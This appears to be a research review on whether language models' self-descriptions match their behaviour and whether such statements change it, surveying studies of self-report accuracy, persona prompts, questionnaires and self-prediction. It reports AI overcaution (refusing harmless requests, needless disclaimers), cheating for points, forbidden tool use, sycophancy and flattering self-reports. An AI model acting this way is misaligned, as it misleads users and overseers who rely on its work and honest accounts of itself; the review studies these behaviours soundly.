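The influential replies in these experiments drafted a program, refused a request, accepted a wrong answer or reported a total, and later replies could repeat or build on them. A self-description such as "I never flatter" contains no verdict on a poem, so it gives later replies much less to continue. Gumaan's experiment with failed tool calls gives some reason to expect self-descriptions to have less influence, since describing a failed call affected small models far less than leaving the call itself in the context.

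A model's statement about itself could still act as a commitment. Gemma 3 12B held to an answer more firmly when it could see that answer in its own turn, and a model might hold to a description of itself in the same way. But a model can hold to an answer just by repeating it. Each time it is asked, it could say that it never flatters, and still praise a weak poem.

One reply often contains both a self-description and an action, as in "I never flatter, and the rhymes are forced." If the model's later replies are candid, either part could be the cause. The replay method could separate their effects. An experimenter would replace only the self-description with neutral words in one run and only the criticism in another, then compare the model's verdicts on the next poem.

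## How often do a model's self-statements disagree with its behaviour?

Models' statements about themselves are often wrong. On everyday tasks, 14 models identified their own most common behaviour about half the time, while random guessing would have been right a third of the time. Across 25 models, self-descriptions barely correlated with human ratings of them. Self-descriptions also tend to be flattering, and much of their content would fit any AI assistant equally well. The clearest exception is behaviour that researchers have recently trained into a model. The model can sometimes name this behaviour even though the training examples never described it.

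### Habits on everyday tasks

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct count of mismatches. The researchers ran models three times on each of 86 open-ended tasks with a simulated user, and classified the models' behaviour on 23 axes. One axis is whether a model asks the user questions only before its first answer, only afterwards, at both stages or never. Each of 14 models then answered a multiple-choice question about its typical behaviour on every axis, ten times with the options shuffled. The researchers instructed each model to report what it usually does, not what an ideal assistant should do.

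A self-report counted as correct if the model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour. On average, models were correct on 50.9% of the 23 axes, compared with 33.3% for random choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest at 34.8%, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest at 69.6%.

Some of the mismatches may be minor. If a model asks no questions in 49% of tasks and asks them early in 51%, reporting that it never asks counts as an error. A language model also did the classifying, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators in only 83.5% of the cases used to check it. On the other hand, a model could beat random choice just by describing how AI assistants usually behave, so the 17.6-point advantage doesn't necessarily show self-knowledge.

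Models also give advice that conflicts with the statements they endorse. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements into scenarios in which a user needs a recommendation. The 25 models they tested often endorsed statements such as "think before acting" but then recommended impulsive actions.

### Ratings by people

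Most personality questionnaires were written for humans, so a mismatch between a model's answers and its behaviour might only show that the questions don't suit language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) therefore uses 300 new items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, and the answers grouped into five traits. The models also replied to 20 ordinary prompts, five times each. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of these replies, and three language models rated all of them.

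| Trait | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Correlation of human ratings with judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers, offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
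| Mean | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between models' self-reports and human ratings of their behaviour was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18), which is compatible with no relation. Noise in the ratings can't explain this, because even with that noise the correlation could have reached 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. Guardedness had the most reliable ratings, yet its correlation was slightly negative. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than the average model, while the raters judged it 1.92 standard deviations more guarded than average.

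Verbosity is a partial exception, but with only 25 models, its confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also had almost no relation to the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

The models gave nearly the same answers each time they took the questionnaire, so random variation isn't the problem either. But when Contreras replaced direct statements with short scenarios about the same tendencies, the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated. A model can therefore describe itself consistently in one format without that description carrying over to another.

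These correlations compare models with one another, so they don't give the share of self-statements that are false. If all 25 models called themselves candid and all were about equally candid, the correlation would be near zero even though every statement was true. The study shows that self-reports are a poor guide to which models are more guarded or deferential than others.

### Whose behaviour does the description fit?

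A model that says it rarely gives in to pressure could be right simply because most assistants rarely do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this by asking models about themselves and about AI agents in general. They used nine behavioural tests, including ones for sycophancy, lying under pressure, misusing tools and cheating for points. They tested nine models from six developers. Three of the models ran both with and without reasoning, so the results have twelve entries.

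Each test measures how often a model does something under different conditions. The sycophancy test measures how often the model abandons a correct answer in each of several academic subjects when the user insists on another answer. The model then predicts how many times out of 100 it would change its answer in each subject. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, and a model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero.

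| What the prompt contained | Question about the model itself | Same question about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

When models were given only a description, their self-reports were almost useless for predicting when a behaviour would occur. Giving them the exact questions helped, but asking them about AI agents in general worked just as well as asking about themselves. The difference was −0.03 (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.03), so any advantage from asking a model about itself must be small.

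Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). Part of that difference may come from averaging, because the mean of several models' answers contains less random error than one model's answers. In a fairer comparison without averaging, each model's answers correlated only slightly more with its own behaviour (0.27) than with the behaviour of other models (0.25).

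On some tests, a self-report that describes models in general is about as accurate as any self-report could be. Models find the same academic subjects hard, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy was specific to a model. That share rose to as much as about 97% in tests where the model acts as an airline's agent and a customer presses it to break company policy. Self-knowledge could have helped much more in those tests, but self-reports of policy violations still had a correlation of only 0.01 with actual violations. That test had just seven conditions, which weakens the evidence.

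More capable models did not give detectably better self-reports. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' correlation was 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a confidence interval of −0.12 to 0.17.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them. Pretraining data contains plenty of such text, and neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for describing its own tendencies accurately. Contreras similarly suggests that post-training teaches models to present themselves coherently as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match.

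### Flattering answers

Models also make their generic picture of AI agents more favourable when they apply it to themselves. On the six tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, their predictions were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the accuracy test, where a high rate is better, their predictions were 7 points higher for themselves.

A less flattering answer isn't always more accurate. On the cheating test, self-reports averaged 2 points below the measured rates, while answers about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine tests, the typical error was about the same, at 25 points for self-reports and 27 for answers about agents in general.

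Part of the bias seems to come from how models interpret the question. When Blandfort and Pawar asked six of the models what "you" would do, 72% of the answers were exactly zero, compared with 49% when they changed only the subject of the question to AI agents in general. They think "would you" prompts a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while the generic question prompts an estimate of frequency. "I never flatter" can also be read either way, and it may be a sensible policy for an assistant even though it is a poor estimate of how often the assistant flatters.

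Describing the bad behaviour explicitly can make a model deny it more strongly. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was told that the cheating test measured how often a model picks a wrong answer to gain points, its average prediction fell from 75% to zero.

On the test of tool misuse, every model predicted that it would never choose the forbidden tool. For the models whose behaviour varied enough to score, these predictions were 42 points too low on average. But GPT-5.5 never chose the forbidden tool in the final test, so its prediction was correct. Blandfort and Pawar had to leave such cases out of the correlations, because a rate that is always zero has no variation to predict. Their headline figures therefore omit some cases in which a model's statement matched its behaviour.

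### Reports of newly trained behaviour

Models describe their own behaviour more accurately when researchers have just trained them to behave in a particular way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models on examples that demonstrated risk-seeking decisions without describing the behaviour. When they asked such a model to describe its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure".

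General knowledge of AI assistants is unlikely to explain these answers. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) provide a stronger test, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using random weights for each attribute of the options, such as rent and floor area in a choice between flats (an invented example). The models could report these weights accurately without seeing their choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from general knowledge of AI assistants.

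A model's self-reports can also change when training changes its behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 first on data that made it broadly harmful, then on data that reversed the effect. The harmful version rated itself as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned versions rated themselves.

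### How the weights can produce an accurate report

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes the behaviour and the description together. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small change to a model, called a rank-1 adapter, is enough for it to describe a trained behaviour. If a layer normally turns its input x into Wx, the adapter changes the output to

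Wx + (a·x)b,

where a and b are vectors learned in fine-tuning. The number a·x depends on the input, but the added vector always lies along b. If moving the activations along b makes a risky lottery more probable as a choice, it may also make the word "risk-seeking" more probable as a self-description. The model would then give an accurate report without examining its own past choices.

The same paper found that a single steering vector could reproduce the full behavioural effect. In separate work, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to seek risk using only a steering vector, and the models could still report the tendency. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes this as evidence of introspection, meaning that a model uses privileged access to its own internal states. A shared direction would explain the result more simply, though it doesn't rule introspection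 out.

One possible reason models report the effects of narrow fine-tuning more easily than their ordinary character is that those effects are simpler to describe. In the lottery experiment, the training examples all favour one kind of choice, which a single word describes. A model's ordinary tendency to flatter comes from several stages of training and varies with the user, the subject and the wording of the request. Blandfort and Pawar argue that a model producing a single reply doesn't represent its rate of behaviour across many situations, so it may have no such rate to consult. A model can also more easily say whether it is cautious or risk-seeking, after training that favours one extreme, than predict in which of 23 academic subjects it will give in most often.

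The same distinction may explain an apparent contradiction with earlier work by Binder and colleagues. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites their finding that a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models do, even when those models have been trained on records of that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar point out that Binder and colleagues studied a model's response to a single prompt, which the model might predict by working out what it would say.

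Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the improvement didn't transfer broadly to other tests. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so a model's description of itself could be partly out of date. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe what they have learned, but not reliably unless researchers train them to do so.

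### What this means for conflicts

Models' self-statements disagree with their dispositions often enough that conflicts should arise in ordinary conversations, even when no experimenter inserts a false statement. But a particular self-statement may be true, as GPT-5.5's denial of tool misuse was, so experimenters need to measure the model's default behaviour.

Models that behave differently often describe themselves in the same way, so users can learn little about a model from its self-statements.

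Agreement between a model's self-statement and its later behaviour does not show that the statement affected the behaviour. A model fine-tuned to seek risk will choose risky lotteries whether or not it has described itself, because its weights produce both the choices and the description. To find out whether the description affects the choices, an experimenter has to compare the model's choices with and without the description in the context.

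## When a self-statement and a disposition disagree, does the statement change behaviour?

A self-statement can probably change a model's behaviour if the opposing disposition is weak, or if the statement names the exact choice the model is about to make. A general description of character seems to have much less effect. The evidence is indirect, because no published study seems to have put a sentence such as "I never flatter" in an assistant turn and measured how much the model flattered afterwards. In the closest experiments, researchers gave models a persona, had them fill in a questionnaire before a task, or asked them to predict their next reply.

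### An estimate for one sentence

The log-odds formula for demonstrations gives a rough idea of how much a self-statement might change behaviour. Suppose one self-statement adds 1.5 to the log-odds of the behaviour it describes. This value is invented and matches that of a single demonstration in the earlier examples.

| Log-odds of the behaviour before the statement | Probability before | Probability after |
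|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.25% | 1.1% |
| −4 | 1.8% | 7.6% |
| −2.2 | 10% | 33% |
| −1 | 27% | 62% |

The statement multiplies the odds of the behaviour by about 4.5 in every row. This has little effect on a model that almost never shows the behaviour, but it reverses the default of a model that starts at log-odds of −1. A model that praises weak poems nine times out of ten starts at −2.2 for a candid reply. After reading "I never flatter", it would still praise two weak poems in three. At this strength, one statement can override a default only if the model follows that default less than about 82% of the time.

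A small experiment could easily miss the statement's effect on a firm disposition. In 1,000 replies, a model at −6 would show the behaviour two or three times without the statement and about 11 times with it. In 50 replies, it might well never show the behaviour, with or without the statement.

The estimate counts a sentence of self-description as one demonstration, which may overstate its effect. Flatterers also say they never flatter, so the sentence is weaker evidence of candour than a criticism of a poem would be. It also gives the model no example of criticism to copy.

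The sentence "I never flatter" could even make praise more likely. People sometimes say this just before paying a compliment, to make the compliment more convincing, and a model may have learned the pattern from human writing.

However, a description covers every later case rather than the single case a demonstration shows. In the regression task that Nguyen, Jiang and Kong studied, a precise description that was certain to apply was as useful as many demonstrations. A model with good reason to trust a self-statement might therefore give it much more weight than a single example.

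### Persona prompts and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether giving a model a personality changes what it does as well as how it describes itself. Their 12 instruction-tuned models ranged from Qwen2.5 1.5B to Llama 3.1 405B and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They wrote prompts in three styles for two personas, one agreeable and one with strong self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. Each prompt used words typical of the trait.

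The test for the agreeable persona measured sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Changing its answer to agree with the user counted as sycophantic. The test for the self-regulation persona measured risk-taking in a card game. The model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. Among humans, agreeable people tend to be more sycophantic, and people with strong self-regulation tend to take fewer risks.

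The researchers then fitted logistic regressions that predict from a model's scores whether its prompt contained the persona. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of the persona being present for a one-standard-deviation rise in a score. If the persona strongly changes a score, that score's coefficient is far from zero. The ranges in the table cover the three prompt styles.

| Persona | Coefficient for the trait in the questionnaire | Coefficient for behaviour |
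|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Self-regulating | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

A one-standard-deviation rise in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the agreeable persona was present by 37 to 81. For sycophancy, the multiplier was 0.95 to 1.4, a small effect that was statistically significant in at least one style of prompt. No effect on risk-taking was significant.

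These coefficients measure how well a score reveals the persona, so they can't be used as the effect of a statement in the log-odds formula. The two columns also aren't strictly comparable, because the questionnaire regressions used six trait scores at once and the behavioural regressions used one. That difference is unlikely to explain the large gap between the columns.

Part of the gap may arise because the prompt is more directly relevant to the questionnaire than to the sycophancy test. When a prompt describes a model as agreeable, the context already contains the answer to a questionnaire item about agreeableness. The sycophancy test also requires the model to infer how an agreeable character would respond to disagreement over a moral question, and an agreeable person can hold firm moral views. Even the self-reports didn't change exactly as intended, since the self-regulation prompt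 had a larger coefficient for conscientiousness (4.2 to 4.8) than for self-regulation itself.

Other persona prompts have changed behaviour a great deal. For example, the two-sentence Voldemort prompt led GPT-4.1 to advise a leader on silencing journalists, a question to which the character is clearly relevant. The weak results in *The Personality Illusion* may apply mainly to lists of trait words and to tasks only loosely related to those traits.

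A persona prompt is also an instruction from outside the model, and developers train models to follow instructions. If such a prompt has little effect on an action, the same words in an assistant turn will probably have no greater effect.

### Self-reports in the same conversation and in separate ones

Han and colleagues gave the models the questionnaires and the tasks in separate conversations. A model's answers about itself were not in its context when it did the task, so they could not affect its behaviour.

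*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared giving a model the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations with giving it both in the same conversation. The separate conversations used the same model, temperature and system prompt, but the model could not see its earlier answers. The study tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1.

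The questionnaire was about the coming task instead of broad traits. The model rated, from 1 to 7, its agreement with statements about its intention to follow a named policy and its attitude towards that policy. Each task had two policies, which the researchers used in different runs. For sycophancy, one policy was to rely on independent judgement and the other was to defer to others when uncertain. The prompts did not tell the model to act on its answers.

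The four tasks included the moral dilemmas and the card game from the earlier study. In the honesty task, the model answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice, to test whether its confidence was well calibrated. The implicit association task measured whether the model linked social groups with stereotyped words. The table shows the correlation between how strongly a model endorsed a policy and how closely its behaviour fitted that policy.

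| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit association | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Comparing behaviour with and without the questionnaire in the context helps to separate two explanations for a correlation between statement and behaviour. If the weights produce both, as in models trained to seek risk, the correlation should remain when the questionnaire is removed. If the questionnaire's presence in the context causes the behaviour, the correlation should disappear.

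Sycophancy fits the second explanation. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly consistent between the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). Honesty and implicit association fit the first explanation better, since both correlations remained when the models could no longer see their answers.

For implicit association, however, statements and behaviour were negatively correlated. The models tended to endorse sorting words without bias, yet they produced stereotyped associations. The negative correlation may reflect how Kocielnik and colleagues scored behaviour, rather than greater bias in the models with the strongest statements. They scored it by how well it fitted the policy in the questionnaire, so the same stereotyped answers fitted the policy of unbiased sorting poorly and the policy of going by intuition well. The models showed about the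 same bias whichever policy they had read about, so endorsing unbiased sorting more than intuition would be enough to produce a negative correlation. On this reading, the statements failed to change the behaviour.

The honesty link also persists because of a few models. In separate conversations, correlations were between 0.86 and 0.97 for Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, but no higher than 0.15 for seven others. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to act against its statements even in the same conversation, with correlations of −0.40 for sycophancy and −0.73 for honesty.

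### Did the answers matter, or only the questions?

The sycophancy results show that something in the conversation changed the models' behaviour, but it may not have been their statements about themselves. A questionnaire about independent judgement repeatedly uses that phrase, which could have influenced the models whatever they answered.

The average rates of deferring to the other person's opinion support this suspicion.

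| Questionnaire before the task | Rate of deferring |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| About deferring when uncertain | 43% |
| About broad personality traits | 17% |
| About independent judgement | 0% |

The questionnaire about broad traits, such as agreeableness and openness, was the Big Five Inventory. It mentions neither moral dilemmas nor deferring, and the models' scores on it didn't predict how often they deferred. Yet the rate of deferring fell from 55% to 17% in models that had filled it in. That is a change of about −1.8 in log-odds, slightly larger than the invented effect of one self-statement. Text about a model can therefore change its behaviour without making the behaviour match the description. Even the questionnaire about deferring made the models defer slightly less.

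Kocielnik and colleagues also compared pairs of runs that had the same settings but opposite policies. If the strength of a model's endorsement affected its behaviour, pairs with a larger difference in ratings should also show a larger difference in behaviour. For sycophancy, the two differences were unrelated (−0.02). Behaviour depended heavily on which policy the questionnaire named, but apparently not on how strongly the model agreed with it.

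This doesn't rule out an effect of self-statements, because each statement consists of a question and its answer. A model that agrees it intends to judge independently has said something different from one that agrees it intends to defer, even if both choose the same number. To separate the effect of the questions' wording from that of the answers, an experimenter could insert answers that strongly reject the policy in the questions. The wording would be responsible if the model still followed the policy, and the answers would be responsible if it did the opposite.

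The card game gives somewhat better evidence that the answers affect behaviour. Models turned over an average of 8.9 cards without a questionnaire, 8.1 after one about avoiding losses and 18.9 after one about seeking gains. The loss-avoidance questionnaire changed little and agreed with how the models already played, while the gain-seeking one opposed it and more than doubled the number of cards. In the paired comparison, larger differences in endorsement went with larger differences in the number of cards (a correlation of 0.46). However, the system prompt or temperature could have made some runs more responsive to the questionnaire in both their ratings and their play.

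Small differences between runs probably don't explain why the sycophancy link disappeared, because they affect every task and the honesty link mostly survived. Another possibility is that the settings the paired runs shared were too weak to give a model the same character in both conversations. To test this, the researchers added one of 30 personas to each pair, such as a former Olympic discus thrower or a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. Self-reports became more consistent across conversations, with the correlation for intentions rising from 0.53 to 0.67. But the correlation between statements and sycophancy rose only from −0.07 to 0.09, and no model that had lost its overall link regained it.

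The effect on sycophancy is also too large for weak dispositions alone to explain. Several models, including Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3.1, deferred in 75% to 100% of cases without a questionnaire, but hardly ever after the questionnaire about independent judgement. Even a fall from 75% to 1% changes the log-odds by −5.7, nearly four times the invented estimate for one sentence. The questionnaire contained at least a dozen statements about the policy, so its effect doesn't measure what a single statement can do. It does show that a page of text about an intended behaviour, with the model's own ratings, can override a fairly firm default.

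### Predicting the next reply

Camassa and Shiller ran a second version of their experiment on instructions and contrary replies. After the inserted replies and before the final question, they asked the model to predict whether it would give the instructed phrase ("USA", for example) or the repeated one ("EU"), and to explain briefly. They tested all 13 models, but only with fixed phrases.

The table gives the results for seven of the models. The first and third columns of figures show how often the models followed the instruction.

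| Model | Without predicting | Predicted it would follow the instruction | After predicting | Predictions that proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 21% | 33% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 45% | 58% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 5% | 14% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 30% | 66% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 14% | 93% | 21% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 10% | 10% | nearly 100% |

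Making a prediction raised the rate of following the instruction by 23 percentage points in GPT-5.2 and lowered it by 27 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper reports an average change of about −3 points, although the simple average of its figures for the 13 models is closer to −1. Both averages are small because large changes in opposite directions cancel out.

The direction of the changes is more informative. In every model except Claude Opus 4.6 (12 of the 13), the rate moved towards what the model had predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, nearly always predicted that it would continue the pattern, and it then did so more often than before.

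The results for Qwen3 30B suggest that asking the model to predict its behaviour changed that behaviour. If asking had no effect, the model would have followed the instruction about 4% of the time, as it had before. It predicted that it would follow the instruction in about 10% of cases, so at least 5% of its predictions would have been wrong, but only 0.2% were. Either the prediction changed the reply, or the request for a prediction changed both.

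A prediction doesn't always work this way. GPT-5.2 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 22% of cases and followed it in 33%. Its predictions were wrong in 55% of cases, which is the sum of those two figures. If every prediction and reply counted as one phrase or the other, the two groups can hardly have overlapped. When GPT-5.2 followed the instruction, it had nearly always predicted that it wouldn't, so the increase can't have come from acting on its predictions.

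Camassa and Shiller suggest that the request for a prediction reminded some models of the instruction. The request mentioned both phrases and also interrupted the row of identical replies. A control in which the user mentioned both phrases without asking for a prediction would show how much of the change was due to the reminder. Llama 3.3 70B usually predicted that it would continue the pattern, yet it followed the instruction 93% of the time, so a contrary prediction can have little effect when the tendency to follow the instruction is strong.

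A prediction resembles a self-statement because in both the model describes its own behaviour, in its own turn, before it acts. But a prediction concerns only the next reply, and in this experiment it could contain the exact phrase the model would use next, so a model that predicts "EU" and then answers "EU" may simply be copying. A self-statement such as "I never flatter" covers an indefinite number of later replies and doesn't supply the wording for any of them.

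The models also wrote their own predictions, so whatever made a model predict a phrase could also have made it output that phrase. Inserting a randomly chosen prediction in the assistant turn would rule this out. If the final reply then followed the inserted prediction, the text would have caused the change, at least for behaviour that the model could copy.

### Self-descriptions that lead to more self-descriptions

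A model's statements about itself might influence its later statements even if they don't influence its actions. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients and asked about their past, relationships and fears. The models repeatedly described their training as a source of shame, constraint or fear of replacement. Such a story could build up over a conversation, because each answer gives the model more of it to continue.

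To test this, the researchers compared conversations that kept their history with conversations that had it removed. The human or automated coders didn't know which condition each reply came from. The themes appeared about as often in both conditions (a difference of 0.13 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41), so the data are compatible with no effect or a modest one.

The models could evidently produce these descriptions from their weights, the questions and the role, without their earlier answers. But the removed answers agreed with what the models already tended to say, so keeping them would have added little. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the history contained a self-description that the model wouldn't normally give. The average could also hide a rise in one model family and a fall in another.

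Even a large effect here would have been an effect on the model's statements. The persona prompts showed that statements can change greatly while behaviour hardly changes.

### Two readings of the evidence

One reading is that self-description has little effect on behaviour. This explains why trait words hardly changed sycophancy or risk-taking, why models that endorsed unbiased sorting still produced stereotypes, and why Llama 3.3 70B mostly ignored its own predictions. It also fits the therapy experiment, where the models described themselves in much the same way with or without their earlier answers. On this reading, the weights and the immediate prompt account for the behaviour in all these cases.

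This reading does not easily explain the large changes in behaviour that followed the questionnaires about independent judgement and seeking gains. It can account for them only if the wording of the questions caused them. That explanation is plausible for sycophancy, where the strength of a model's endorsement made no difference, but less convincing for the card game.

The other reading is that a model's self-description steers its later behaviour. This explains why statements and sycophancy matched only when both were in the same conversation, and why most models moved towards their predictions. It doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 acted against its predictions, or why filling in a broad personality questionnaire reduced deferring regardless of the scores the model gave itself. It also requires treating a persona prompt as a poor kind of self-description, even though the prompt changed the models'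 questionnaire answers as intended.

The log-odds estimate can reconcile some of these results, because the same text should have little visible effect on a firm disposition and a large one on a weak disposition. Stereotyped associations hardly changed under any questionnaire, which fits a firm disposition. But the strength of the disposition can't explain everything, because in the card game, trait words about self-control had almost no effect, while statements about how to play had a large one. This contrast suggests that a statement has more influence when it describes what to do in the task, although the two studies used somewhat different sets of models, and a cautious prompt had less room to reduce the number of cards than a bold one had to raise it.

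If a self-statement can change behaviour, its wording matters as much as its sincerity. "I am an honest person" would do little to stop a model from praising a weak poem. "I never flatter" is more relevant, but the model would still have to infer what a candid reply should contain. "When the rhymes are forced, I say so" specifies both the situation and the response, so it should have the best chance of changing the model's reply.
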